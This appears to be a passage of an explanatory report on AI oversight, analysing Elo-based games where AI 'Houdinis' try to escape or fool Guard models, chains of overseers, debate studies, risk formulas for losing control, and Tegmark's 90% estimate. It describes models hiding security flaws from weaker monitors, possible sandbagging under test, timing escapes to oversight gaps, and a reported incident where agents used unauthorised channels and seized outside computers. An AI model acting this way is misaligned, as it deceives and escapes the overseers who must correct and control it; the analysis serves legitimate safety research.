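The ratings would also be hard to extend to superintelligence. If two systems both give answers too good for voters to judge, the voters may prefer them about equally, even though one is much more capable. A superintelligence could then have a modest general Elo only because people didn't understand how good its answers were.

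The deception in the games was role-play. The researchers told the models to deceive or escape because many of them were proprietary and could not be retrained to behave this way. A Houdini's rating therefore reflects both its skill and its willingness to play the part. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames so often that the researchers left it out. Another model might have agreed to play but made little effort, which would look the same as a lack of skill. An AI that really wanted to escape might try much harder than a model playing a role, or it might deliberately do badly if it suspected a test. Nobody can tell from these games which effect would be larger, or whether it would grow as models improved.

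Another problem with Wargames is that its result depends on a language model's judgment. The narrator was always Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was also one of the contestants, so it judged some games in which it was playing. Its stories also repeated details, with the same invented scientist appearing in 12% of the transcripts. The escaping AI's results stayed flat as models grew stronger, which could mean that stronger models were no better at planning an escape, or that the narrator couldn't distinguish a good plan from a mediocre one. Engels and colleagues suggest that all the models used similar strategies, so the stronger ones didn't win more, but they relied on the narrator to assess the strategies too. Telling the narrator to be stricter made little difference.

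### Measurements with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the four games with models from late 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the slopes still hold. The closest later work is on debate and Werewolf, a version of Mafia.

Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, measured lying and lie detection separately in Werewolf. They describe language models as convincing deceivers that are still weak at detecting deception. Kao (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, simulated 35 games of Mafia with GPT-4o, by then an old model, and had another model guess the Mafia players from the transcripts. Its guesses were less accurate than for 28 games between humans, which suggests that GPT-4o blended in better than the human players did.

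These findings do not contradict the 2025 result for Mafia, because models can be worse at detecting lies than at telling them and still improve faster at detection. To measure how fast each skill improves, researchers would have to rate many models in both roles and compare the ratings with the models' general ability.

One Werewolf benchmark, described in *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, comes close to this by giving each model one Elo rating as a werewolf and another as a villager. GPT-5 was well ahead, with an overall rating of 1,492 according to The Decoder. The other models' strengths varied by role, so a single measure of general ability might not predict performance in either role very well.

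Google added Werewolf to its public Game Arena in February 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places in chess, poker and Werewolf. This fits the assumption that general ability carries over into particular games, but an overall ranking does not measure whether deceivers or detectors gain more from that ability.

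More capable models aren't always better overseers. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested nine models as safety monitors and found no sign that the more capable ones came closer to the best possible score. With so few models, the test could easily have missed a modest relationship between capability and score.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard the proposer's defence without a critic.

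The critic helped in the three most capable of the five model pairings. With Claude Opus 4.6 as proposer and critic and Opus 4.5 as judge, the judge's score rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it rose by 14 points. In the other two pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and judges tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single criticism provided most of the benefit.

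This suggests that debate can still work with much stronger models than those of early 2025. But five pairings are too few to establish a slope, and the researchers could not fully separate the critic's advantage from other differences in ability.

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a less encouraging result in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about 10 little-known scientific and technological developments, and asked the judges for an answer before and after reading the debate. The table includes the judges that had not been told to start with a particular belief.

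| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | no |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | no |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% | yes |

Among the AI judges, accuracy after the debate ranged from 48% for the small Gemma model to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of this accuracy came from what the judges already believed before the debate, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, so the final scores don't show that more capable judges get much more out of debate.

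The same problem could affect the 2025 measurements. Engels and colleagues rated judges on their verdicts after the debate, so the upward slope may partly reflect how many answers the stronger judges already knew. This is quite likely with TruthfulQA, because a well-informed model can recognise a popular misconception without hearing any arguments. A judge supervising a superintelligence would often lack such knowledge.

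Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges, which is relevant to Mafia because one model plays all the villagers. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, they instructed some judges to start with a true belief and others with a false one. During discussion, outvoted judges who started with the true belief gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those who started with the false belief switched to the correct answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, outvoted judges gave up the correct answer 11.1% of the time and switched to it 27.8% of the time, so discussion favoured the truth. Villagers played by a mixture of models might therefore be better at finding the Mafia member, and their rating might rise with general ability at a different rate.

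## Chains of overseers and their estimated success rates

Each game in the previous section has one Guard and one Houdini. A superintelligence might be so much more capable than any model people already trust that the Guard would almost certainly lose. Engels and colleagues therefore calculate what happens if developers divide the gap into smaller steps. In this approach, called nested scalable oversight, each newly trusted model becomes the Guard for the next, up to the final Houdini.

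### How many steps a chain should have

Four numbers describe the problem:

- the slope of the Guard's rating against general Elo, m<sub>G</sub>
- the slope of the Houdini's rating, m<sub>H</sub>
- the general gap, Δ<sub>gen</sub>, which is the final Houdini's general Elo minus the first Guard's
- the domain gap, Δ<sub>dom</sub>, which is the final Houdini's rating in the game minus the first Guard's

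The domain gap can be negative even when the general gap is large, because some games are much easier for the Guard.

The developer chooses the number of steps, n, and divides the general gap equally among them. Every Guard has to win, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step:

P(n) = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>

Adding steps makes each contest easier, because the Houdini is closer in ability to its Guard, but it also creates more chances to fail. If both slopes are 1, every contest in the chain is equally hard and the formula becomes

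P(n) = [1 + 10<sup>(Δ<sub>dom</sub> − Δ<sub>gen</sub> + Δ<sub>gen</sub>/n)/400</sup>]<sup>−n</sup>

Engels and colleagues illustrate this with a general gap of 500 and a domain gap of 300. With one step, the Guard is 300 points behind in the game and wins 15.1% of the time. With two steps, each Guard is only 50 points behind and wins 42.9% of the time, so both win 18.4% of the time. With three, each Guard is slightly ahead, but all three win only 16.4% of the time, so two steps are best. The last two rows of the table extend the calculation to longer chains.

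| Steps | Guard's lead in each contest | Chance of winning each contest | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | −50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | +33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | +75 | 60.6% | 13.5% |
| 10 | +150 | 70.3% | 3.0% |

In this example, a Guard facing a Houdini of equal general ability would be 200 points ahead and would win 76% of the time. Making the steps smaller cannot raise any Guard's win rate above 76%, so a very long chain is almost certain to fail at some step.

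Chains can help much more in games that favour the Guard. If the domain gap is still 300 but the general gap is 1,000, a single step succeeds 15.1% of the time, as before, while six steps succeed 76% of the time. Six steps do this well despite the larger general gap because the first steps are easy. If a Houdini needs 1,000 points of extra general ability to get only 300 points ahead in the game, Houdinis near the Guard's own level must be very weak at it.

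But a developer usually can't widen one gap without widening the other. A Houdini 1,000 general points above the first Guard would be 800 points ahead in the game from the table. The best chain would then have four steps and succeed 3.4% of the time, which is 18.4% squared. When the slopes are equal, doubling the distance to the target roughly squares the chance of success.

Engels and colleagues also prove what happens at the extremes when both slopes are 1. If the game strongly favours the Guards, the best number of steps approaches

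n = Δ<sub>gen</sub> × ln 10 / 400

This amounts to one step for about every 174 points of general Elo. A gap of 1,500 points gives 8.6 steps, and a numerical search found that nine were best. If the game strongly favours the Houdinis, the best number approaches 1, because each Guard is then so likely to lose that adding a second contest would lower the overall chance of success more than narrowing the gap would raise it. One step is also best when the two gaps are equal, because no Guard can then reach a 50% chance of winning.

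When the slopes are unequal, the contests get easier or harder for the Guard along the chain. They get easier in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, so the best number of steps grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code, where the Guards eventually lose their early lead, the researchers found that two steps are best for a middle range of gaps and one step is best for smaller or larger gaps.

### The four estimates

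Engels and colleagues then put the slopes and starting ratings from their four games into this model. For a general gap of 400 points, the best chains have these chances of success:

| Game | Estimated chance that every Guard wins |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances generally fall further as the final Houdini gets stronger. These results are for the best number of steps, so a developer who chose a worse number would have a lower chance of success.

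Debate has by far the highest estimated success rate, at 51.7%, but a judge who tossed a coin would pick the right side half the time. The researchers give this as the reason the success rate in Debate settles near 50% for stronger Houdinis. The same estimate would be more impressive for a chain of two debates, since two coin-tossing judges would both be right only 25% of the time. But a longer chain would help little, because the debaters' rating barely changes with general ability, so dividing the ability gap into smaller steps makes the first debate only slightly easier.

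Other researchers often leave out this caveat when they cite the result. Elasky and colleagues say that debate has the highest success rate of the four games, but don't mention the coin toss. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a paper about deception in negotiations between models, summarises all four results as success rates that "fall below 52%". This is true, but it suggests much better odds than 9.4%.

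Engels and colleagues add that random players almost never win the other three games. This is hard to reconcile with the rules of two of them. In Mafia, players who voted someone out at random each day would catch the Mafia member in 38% of games that start with a day and 47% of games that start with a night. In Backdoor Code, a Guard that decided whether to flag each program by tossing a coin would catch half of the working backdoors, and the rules as described include no penalty for false alarms.

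So the estimates of 13.5% and 10.0% either come from multiplying probabilities across several steps or imply Guards that do worse than chance. A Guard can do worse than chance if a clever Mafia member talks the villagers into voting out innocent players. But the win rate alone is a poor measure of useful oversight, because the coin-tossing code reviewer would beat the estimate for Backdoor Code while rejecting half of all honest programs.

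### Beyond the tested range

The tested models span only 274 points. That range covers the 200-point contests in a two-step chain, but even if the chain started with the weakest model tested, its final Houdini would have to be stronger than any model in the experiments. Researchers could check at least part of this extrapolation with models released since April 2025.

In Backdoor Code, the weakest Guards won about half or more of their contests against even the strongest Houdinis, but the estimated oversight success rate at a 400-point gap is 10.0%. Some of this fall could come from starting the chain with a more capable Guard, because the Houdinis' advantage in this game grows with general ability. Either way, the 10.0% figure depends on extrapolating the fitted lines.

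Small errors in the lines have large effects on the estimated success rate. In the worked example, the domain gap is 300 and the best chain succeeds 18.4% of the time. With a gap of 200, the best chain would succeed 32.7% of the time, and with a gap of 400, 9.1%.

Engels and colleagues also assume that the lines never flatten, although their own theory predicts that skill at any game eventually reaches a ceiling. Their estimate is too low if the Houdinis reach the ceiling first and too high if the Guards do. In the worked example, the best chain would succeed 25% of the time if the Houdinis stopped improving at the game 100 general points below the target, but only about 15% of the time if the Guards stopped improving 100 points above where they started. If the first Guard were already at its ceiling, a chain would not help, because smarter Guards would be no better at the game.

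The slopes may also depend more on the method of oversight than on the models. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested how well judges detect deception in records of AI agents' behaviour, using 200 deceptive and 200 honest records for each size of agent. When language models judged the records directly, their accuracy fell as the agents grew larger. In the alternative method, the language model extracted only simple facts, and a program checked the logic mechanically. Accuracy with this method stayed above 90%, even when a judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) assessed an agent with 72 billion. A developer using a method like this might have a much flatter Houdini line than those in the four games, at least for deception that shows up as a contradiction between simple facts.

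*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that debate provably favours the truth under idealised assumptions, even when the debaters are much stronger than the judge. This is consistent with the 51.7% figure, which came from an ordinary three-round debate between models that had not been trained to debate. The proof suggests that a better form of debate could beat the extrapolated line. However, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) object in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that existing debate methods rely on people to judge each small part of an argument correctly. In AI safety research, experts may still disagree about some of those parts.

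### When one step affects the next

The product formula treats the steps as independent. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, and acknowledge that the steps in real chains may depend on each other in ways that make errors worse or milder.

In the worked example, each of the two Guards wins 42.9% of the time, so the chain would succeed 18.4% of the time if their results were independent. But the individual success rates are compatible with any rate for the chain from 0% to 42.9%. The rate would be 42.9% if the Guards always succeeded or failed together, perhaps because both relied on the same method, and 0% if the circumstances that helped the first Guard always defeated the second.

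Shared weaknesses can therefore make a chain more likely to succeed than the formula predicts, provided that the success rate of each step stays the same. Safety researchers usually worry about AI systems making the same mistakes, and they are right to when a developer uses several overseers as backups for each other. Suppose two Guards watch each Houdini in the example and one alarm is enough to stop it. If the Guards err independently, each step succeeds 67.3% of the time and the two-step chain succeeds 45% of the time. If they make identical mistakes, the second Guard adds nothing and the chain's success rate stays at 18.4%.

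The evidence suggests that backups would be nearer to the second case. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations for more accurate models and for models from the same developer, the kinds a company would probably choose. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. So a company could easily overestimate how much safety it gains from a panel of its own best models.

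Other dependencies would make the product too optimistic. A model that passes one inspection may have a small flaw that grows in its successors. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) studied models that repeatedly trained on their own outputs. Safety got worse over successive rounds, even though the first model appeared safe and the training began with safe outputs. The experiments covered only two model families, with up to 32 billion parameters, and did not include a chain of overseers. But if something similar happened in a chain, a later Guard would be less trustworthy than the Guards in the four games, so its real success rate would be lower than the measured one.

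Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe a chain in which each generation of AI agents produces the evidence that the next is safe. They worry about failures that could happen without any deception. For example, ten research papers by AI agents might each suggest that the next model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they provide much less reassurance than ten independent studies would. Human reviewers might miss the mistake because people trained the agents to produce work that people approve of.

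The four games count only deliberate attempts to defeat the Guard, so they omit honest mistakes of this kind. Including them would lower the estimated success rates. On the other hand, Bowkis and colleagues distinguish these hidden failures from cases in which researchers know they can't make the next model safe, and so could stop. The product formula doesn't allow for stopping, because it counts every defeat of a Guard as a failure of the whole chain.

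We can avoid assuming independence by requiring a success rate that holds whatever happened earlier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) does this for a person who questions an AI system before accepting its answer. Each check's chance of passing a false claim must stay within a fixed limit however the conversation has gone, even if the AI has steered it. If that limit is 20%, a false claim survives three checks at most 0.8% of the time, whether or not the checks are independent. For nested oversight, this would mean measuring each Guard's success after the earlier steps of a real chain. Finding a limit that holds in every case is difficult, and the method leaves that to the user.

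*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues, more radically, that no general procedure can establish whether an AI that modifies itself will keep its safety properties, and that adding another AI as supervisor only moves the problem to the supervisor. Certifying each stage therefore never provides a lasting certificate for the whole chain. This is a real gap in the chain model, which treats a system as trusted indefinitely once it has passed. But the argument is about certainty for every possible system. A developer could still estimate that a particular system is 95% likely to stay safe over a particular period, or forbid it to modify itself without a new inspection.

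### Oversight in a race with capability

The chain model takes the gap between the first Guard and the final Houdini as given. In practice the gap may widen while developers are still working on their methods of oversight. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, model this as a race. They let A stand for AI capability and S for the capability of oversight, and assume that AI systems do the research on both:

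dA/dt = c A<sup>1−β</sup> [(1 − θ)kA]<sup>λ</sup>

dS/dt = c<sub>S</sub> S<sup>1−β<sub>S</sub></sup> [θkA]<sup>λ<sub>S</sub></sup>

Here θ is the share of research effort that goes to oversight, and c, c<sub>S</sub> and k are constants. The exponent λ measures how much additional effort speeds up progress in capability, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. λ<sub>S</sub> and β<sub>S</sub> measure the same things for oversight.

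If λ is greater than β, capability grows explosively. If λ<sub>S</sub> − β<sub>S</sub> is then smaller than λ − β, the ratio of oversight to capability falls towards zero, whether the developer devotes 1% or 99% of its effort to oversight. If it is larger, the ratio grows without limit. The share of effort determines where the ratio ends up only if the two differences are equal.

A developer could instead move more and more effort from capability to oversight as its AI improves. This can prevent explosive growth, but oversight may still fall behind. Li and colleagues give an example in which the share devoted to oversight approaches 100% and capability grows only exponentially. If both start at 1, oversight reaches about 140 by the time capability reaches 10,000.

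This strengthens the Elo model's conclusion that relative rates of improvement matter more in the long run than who starts ahead. It is also a reason for caution about measuring a company's commitment to safety by its budget. However, nobody has measured the exponents for oversight, and Li and colleagues stress that their illustrations are not forecasts. Their use of the ratio S/A to judge whether oversight is adequate is also an assumption, and real oversight might work at a ratio of 0.1 or fail at 10. A larger budget could still provide valuable time, even if it didn't change the eventual outcome.

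*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) studies simulated populations of models that inherit traits from earlier ones. Most strategies ended in deceptive models that scored well on tests but had little real value, though simulations could stay safe when the evaluators improved and the tests also adapted. The Guards in the Elo model improve from step to step, but their game never changes, so the Elo model can't capture the benefit of adapting the tests.

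The people at the start of the chain have limits too. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a human reviewer who tires as an automated guard refers more decisions to them. Beyond a certain point, further referrals let more dangerous actions through, because the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them properly. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has yet fitted the model to real people. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human overseers long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. They also know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods such as debate in production. The success rates in the four games are therefore estimates for a procedure that companies may not yet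 be using.

### Limiting the long-run error rate

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust oversight during use to keep failures near a chosen rate, rather than predicting how often it will succeed. Their method does not assume that failures are independent.

At each moment, a strong AI agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. One of the options is a cautious fallback, such as doing nothing. Weaker overseers score all the options, and the method adds up how far their scores for each action differ from their scores for the fallback. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

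U − λΔ

where U is the action's usefulness, Δ is the total difference and λ now stands for the level of caution. After the action, the developer observes the harm ℓ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates the caution:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the target rate of harm and η controls the size of the adjustment. A harmful action makes the system more cautious, and a harmless one makes it slightly less so. Overman and Bayati prove that after T actions, the average harm is at most

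α + [(λ<sub>max</sub> − λ<sub>0</sub>)/η + 1] / T

where λ<sub>0</sub> is the starting level of caution and λ<sub>max</sub> is the level at which the system always chooses the fallback. The second term shrinks as T grows. If λ<sub>max</sub> were 3, λ<sub>0</sub> were 0 and η were 0.3, the average after 300 actions could exceed the target by at most 3.7 percentage points. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

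The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions to each, and about half the time they secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed the solutions. Each copy saw only four random files from the rest of the project.

| Method | Chosen solutions with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
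|---|---|---|
| always choose the most thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| calibrated oversight, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| always choose the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% |

Weaker overseers held a stronger agent to the chosen rate, which is more encouraging than most of the estimates for the four games. But the agent lost about half its usefulness and solved only slightly more problems than if it had always chosen the fallback.

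The guarantee also depends on observing harm and being able to correct course afterwards. At a rate of 5%, 15 of the 300 chosen solutions contained a hidden flaw, and the method used such failures to become more cautious. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. A developer overseeing a superintelligence has the safe fallback of not running it, but if the first failure meant a permanent loss of control, nobody could raise λ afterwards.

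## From oversight failures to a probability of losing control

Engels and colleagues never calculate the Compton constant. They consider their four games too simple and recommend testing oversight in more realistic settings. Researchers could study the methods companies use to train models, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. They could also study AI control, which tests safeguards on the assumption that a model is trying to get round them. The chain formula would then turn the new measurements into "an estimate for p, the probability that powerful AI will escape human control".

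This sentence contains a slip. The chain formula gives the probability that every Guard wins, but p is the probability that the AI escapes, so p should be estimated as one minus the formula's result. Taken literally, the sentence would put the risk at 9.4% in Wargames, where the Guards do worst, and at 51.7% in Debate, where they do best, so a developer could reduce its Compton constant by making its overseers worse. The researchers clearly didn't mean this, since they later define the constant as a risk of failure. Subtracting the four success rates from 100% gives failure rates of 48.3% for Debate, 86.5% for Mafia, 90.0% for Backdoor Code and 90.6% for Wargames.

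Even if more realistic tests confirmed a failure rate of 90%, the chance of losing control could be much lower.

### What has to happen for humans to lose control

Suppose a developer has built a superintelligence and is supervising it. For the system to take control, it must act against its overseers, they must fail to stop it, and people must be unable to undo the failure afterwards. The probability of losing control is then

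p = h × f × r

where

- h is the probability that the system acts against its overseers
- f is the probability that oversight fails if it does
- r is the probability that people then cannot reverse the failure

The games measure only f. The researchers told every Houdini to be hostile, which fixes h at 100%, and no game continued after the Houdini won to see whether people could recover. Anyone who uses the failure rate as the Compton constant therefore assumes that h and r are both 100%. The invented figures below show how much this matters if oversight fails 90% of the time.

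| The system is... | h | f | r | Probability of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| certainly hostile, and unstoppable once past its overseers | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| probably hostile, and hard to stop | 70% | 90% | 60% | 38% |
| usually cooperative, and fairly easy to stop | 30% | 90% | 20% | 5.4% |

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 provides some evidence about h, because nobody had told OpenAI's models to attack another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, actions OpenAI calls misaligned with the goals of the tasks it had assigned. So h is above zero for at least some existing systems. But we can't calculate a rate from one incident without knowing in how many similar tests the models kept to their limits. OpenAI had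 also reduced the models' safeguards for these tests, so the incident is little evidence of how often its normal safeguards would fail.

The value of h also depends on what counts as acting against the overseers. Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of RLHF who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, discussed the break-in in a series of lectures in November 2026. According to the summary he and Wiblin published with the text, the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. The main differences were that the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. An agent that breaks rules to complete a task may not care whether engineers switch it off afterwards. If h includes every such agent, it will be fairly high, but r will be low because most of these failures are easy to reverse.

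*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, treats loss of control as a matter of degree. It places three incidents from that summer, involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, at Level 2 on the institute's scale. In all three, an AI system broke through its boundaries and acted against real systems without specific authorisation. A developer using such a scale could estimate how often failures reach each level, instead of choosing a single value for r.

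Tegmark thinks r would be close to 100% for a superintelligence. In The World's October 2025 interview *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, the host asked whether people could pull the plug. Tegmark said no, and compared the idea to unplugging a heat-seeking missile that someone has fired at your plane. The comparison assumes that the machine is already out of reach. A developer can cut the power to a model that runs only in its own data centre, but not to one that has copied itself to other people's computers. The agents at Hugging Face moved partway out of OpenAI's reach by taking over several groups of computers that OpenAI didn't own. So r depends partly on how quickly the developer notices the failure.

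Multiplying separate estimates of h, f and r can also give the wrong result, because a clever system may time its escape attempts to coincide with gaps in oversight. Suppose a company's oversight has gaps 10% of the time, nobody can reverse a failure, and a system attempts to escape on 5% of occasions. If it makes its attempts at random, the chance of losing control on any one occasion is 0.5%. If it can recognise the gaps and makes all its attempts during them, the chance is 5%. Tests with a model that attempts to escape at random would then understate the danger by a factor of ten.

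In a chain of overseers, r should also differ from step to step. In the two-step example from Engels and colleagues, each Guard wins 42.9% of the time, so the chain fails 82% of the time. But the first Houdini is much less capable than the second, so people might well be able to stop it. Suppose a failure at the first step is irreversible 10% of the time and a failure at the second 80% of the time. If everyone stops after the first failure, the chance of losing control permanently is 25%. This figure assumes that somebody notices the first failure. Otherwise the hostile model becomes the trusted overseer of the next one, and the developer is probably worse off than with no chain.

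The product also leaves out some ways of losing control. People could voluntarily hand over decisions to AI until they could no longer take them back, even if the AI never deceived a Guard. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against such a "handover" of society in the post that Common Dreams reported. A developer would have to estimate this risk separately and add it.

### How long control lasts if the risk recurs

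Companies would probably keep building new systems after the first, so Engels and colleagues also consider oversight attempts that recur at regular intervals of length τ. They assume that every attempt has the same probability of failure, p, and that any failure means permanent loss of control.

The chance of still being in control is 1 − p after one attempt, (1 − p)<sup>2</sup> after two, and so on. A period of length t contains t/τ attempts, so the chance of still being in control at the end of it is

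P(t) = (1 − p)<sup>t/τ</sup>

This is the same kind of exponential decay as in radioactive material, so the researchers use the same summary measure. The control half-life is the time after which the probability of still being in control has fallen to one half. Setting P(t) to ½ and taking logarithms of both sides gives

t<sub>½</sub> = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

The table applies the two formulas to three risks: one close to Tegmark's figure, one of 10%, and the three in a million that Pearl Buck attributed to Compton.

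| Risk per attempt | Half-life in intervals | Half-life with one attempt a year | Chance of keeping control through ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.30 | under 4 months | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10% | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 35% |
| 0.0003% (three in a million) | about 231,000 | about 231,000 years | 99.997% |

The half-life of 0.30 intervals is an artefact of treating time as continuous. If the risk arises only when a company launches a new system, the probability of being in control stays at 100% until the first launch and then drops to 10%, without ever being 50%. The half-life is more useful for small risks, for which it is about 0.69 × τ/p. In that range, halving the risk per attempt has almost the same effect as halving the number of attempts a year.

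Even a tiny risk becomes serious if it recurs often enough. At three in a million per attempt, the half-life is about 231,000 years with one attempt a year, but only 26 years with one every hour. Somebody would have to decide what counts as an attempt. If it means training a new superintelligence, τ might be several months. If every task gives a running system a new chance to escape, τ could be a few minutes, although p would presumably be much smaller too.

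The formula also requires the probability of permanent loss of control, not just the failure rate of oversight. Entering a 90% oversight failure rate gives a half-life of 0.30 intervals. For the cooperative, fairly stoppable system in the earlier example, the risk of permanent loss is 5.4%, which gives a half-life of 12.5 intervals, about 40 times longer.

### Why the risk would not stay the same

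It is unlikely that p would stay fixed from one interval to the next. If it changes, the chance of keeping control is the product of the chances at each attempt:

P = (1 − p<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>2</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>3</sub>) × …

Suppose the risk starts at 10% and halves with each attempt because the developers learn from experience. The chance of keeping control never falls below 81%, however many attempts they make, so there is no half-life. If the risk instead doubles each time because the systems keep getting more capable, the chance of keeping control falls to 43% after three attempts.

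Either could happen under the chain model. If every attempt started with the same trusted model and aimed at a stronger superintelligence, p would generally rise, because the estimated success rates fall as the gap in ability widens. But a developer whose first chain succeeded could start the next one with a much more capable Guard. If the gap in general ability stayed the same, later chains would be more likely to succeed in games like Mafia, where Guards gain more from general ability than Houdinis do, and less likely to succeed in games like Backdoor Code, where Houdinis gain more.

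Even if the true risk is the same at every attempt, nobody knows what it is, and that uncertainty changes the chance of keeping control over many attempts. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a method of oversight always works and a 50% chance that it fails 20% of the time. The risk at the first attempt is 10%, as in the middle row of the half-life table. But the chance of keeping control through ten attempts is 55%, compared with 35% if the risk were known to be 10% each time. It never falls below 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the method always works. After ten successes, the developers could be about 90% confident that it does, and the risk at the next attempt would be only about 2%.

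By this reasoning, a long record of success is reassuring, provided that the next system is similar to the earlier ones. A much more capable system, or one that has been waiting for a better opportunity, might behave quite differently. And if the first attempt failed irreversibly, the developers would learn from it too late.

### What Tegmark's 90% rests on

The Guardian attributed Tegmark's 90% to calculations like Compton's, but did not describe the calculations. Tegmark gave a fuller account in November 2025, in a debate with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The moderator, Liron Shapira, asked Tegmark for his "P(doom)", or estimated probability of an AI catastrophe.

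Tegmark answered that in the paper, he and his students had tried to calculate how often the most popular approach to controlling superintelligence fails. He said it failed 92% of the time "in our most optimistic scenario", and he invited anyone with a better method to publish it. Until then, he thought it "definitely over 90% that we lose control" if companies could legally launch a superintelligence and worry about lawsuits later.

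The 92% is hard to find in the paper's results. At a gap of 400 points, Debate has the lowest failure rate of the four games, at 48.3%. A larger gap would not explain the difference, because the success rate in Debate settles near 50%. Tegmark may have meant the best possible chain in the least favourable game. The best chain in Wargames fails 90.6% of the time at 400 points, and its failure rate could plausibly reach 92% at a slightly larger gap. But a listener would naturally take 92% to be the lowest failure rate in the paper.

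Tegmark does not appear to have published a calculation that leads from these failure rates to his own figure. The Wargames result would give a 90% risk of losing control only if h × r were at least 99.3%, which means it would have to be almost certain that the superintelligence was hostile and that people could not recover. The Debate result would give only 48.3% for a single attempt, even if both were certain.

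Repeated attempts could raise the probability above 90% even without assuming the most pessimistic game. If each attempt independently had a 48.3% chance of permanent failure, the chance of at least one failure in four attempts would be 93%, and an unregulated race might well involve four or more. But Tegmark did not make this argument in the debate. He went directly from the failure rate of one oversight method to the outcome of having no regulation.

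Before he had these results, Tegmark also already believed that humans would lose control. In November 2024, about five months before the paper came out, he told Nextgov that there was no evidence AGI could be controlled. His comparison with a zoo, which he repeated in the interview with The World, is a reasonable argument for expecting a superintelligence to win a conflict with us. But it gives no percentage, and unlike AI developers, the caged animals didn't design humans or test them before release. The 90% is probably best understood as Tegmark's own judgment, which the experiments support but do not determine.

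Ball questioned whether a company would release such a system. He suspected that if a model seemed likely to overthrow the US government, its developer would withhold it and call the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, would not have sold it if they had known what it would do. Ball's argument covers only systems that look dangerous, not dangerous systems that pass their tests. Withholding a model also doesn't always prevent harm, since the model mainly responsible for the break-in of July 2026 had never been released.

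Later in the debate, Tegmark stressed that his 90% figure assumed "no regulation" and said that he was "actually quite optimistic". He expects China to forbid a race to superintelligence, and thinks the American security establishment is beginning to see the danger. If he believed there was an 80% chance that governments would step in and that this would remove the risk, his overall probability of losing control would be 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. He gave no such figure in the debate, but a reader who sees only the 90% could easily think he is far more pessimistic than he is.

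### What he has said since the July incident

Tegmark does not seem to have raised his figure after the break-in at Hugging Face. In his Democracy Now! interview at the end of July, he said only that "we might lose control over what's happening here on Earth" if there were millions or billions of robots smarter than humans.

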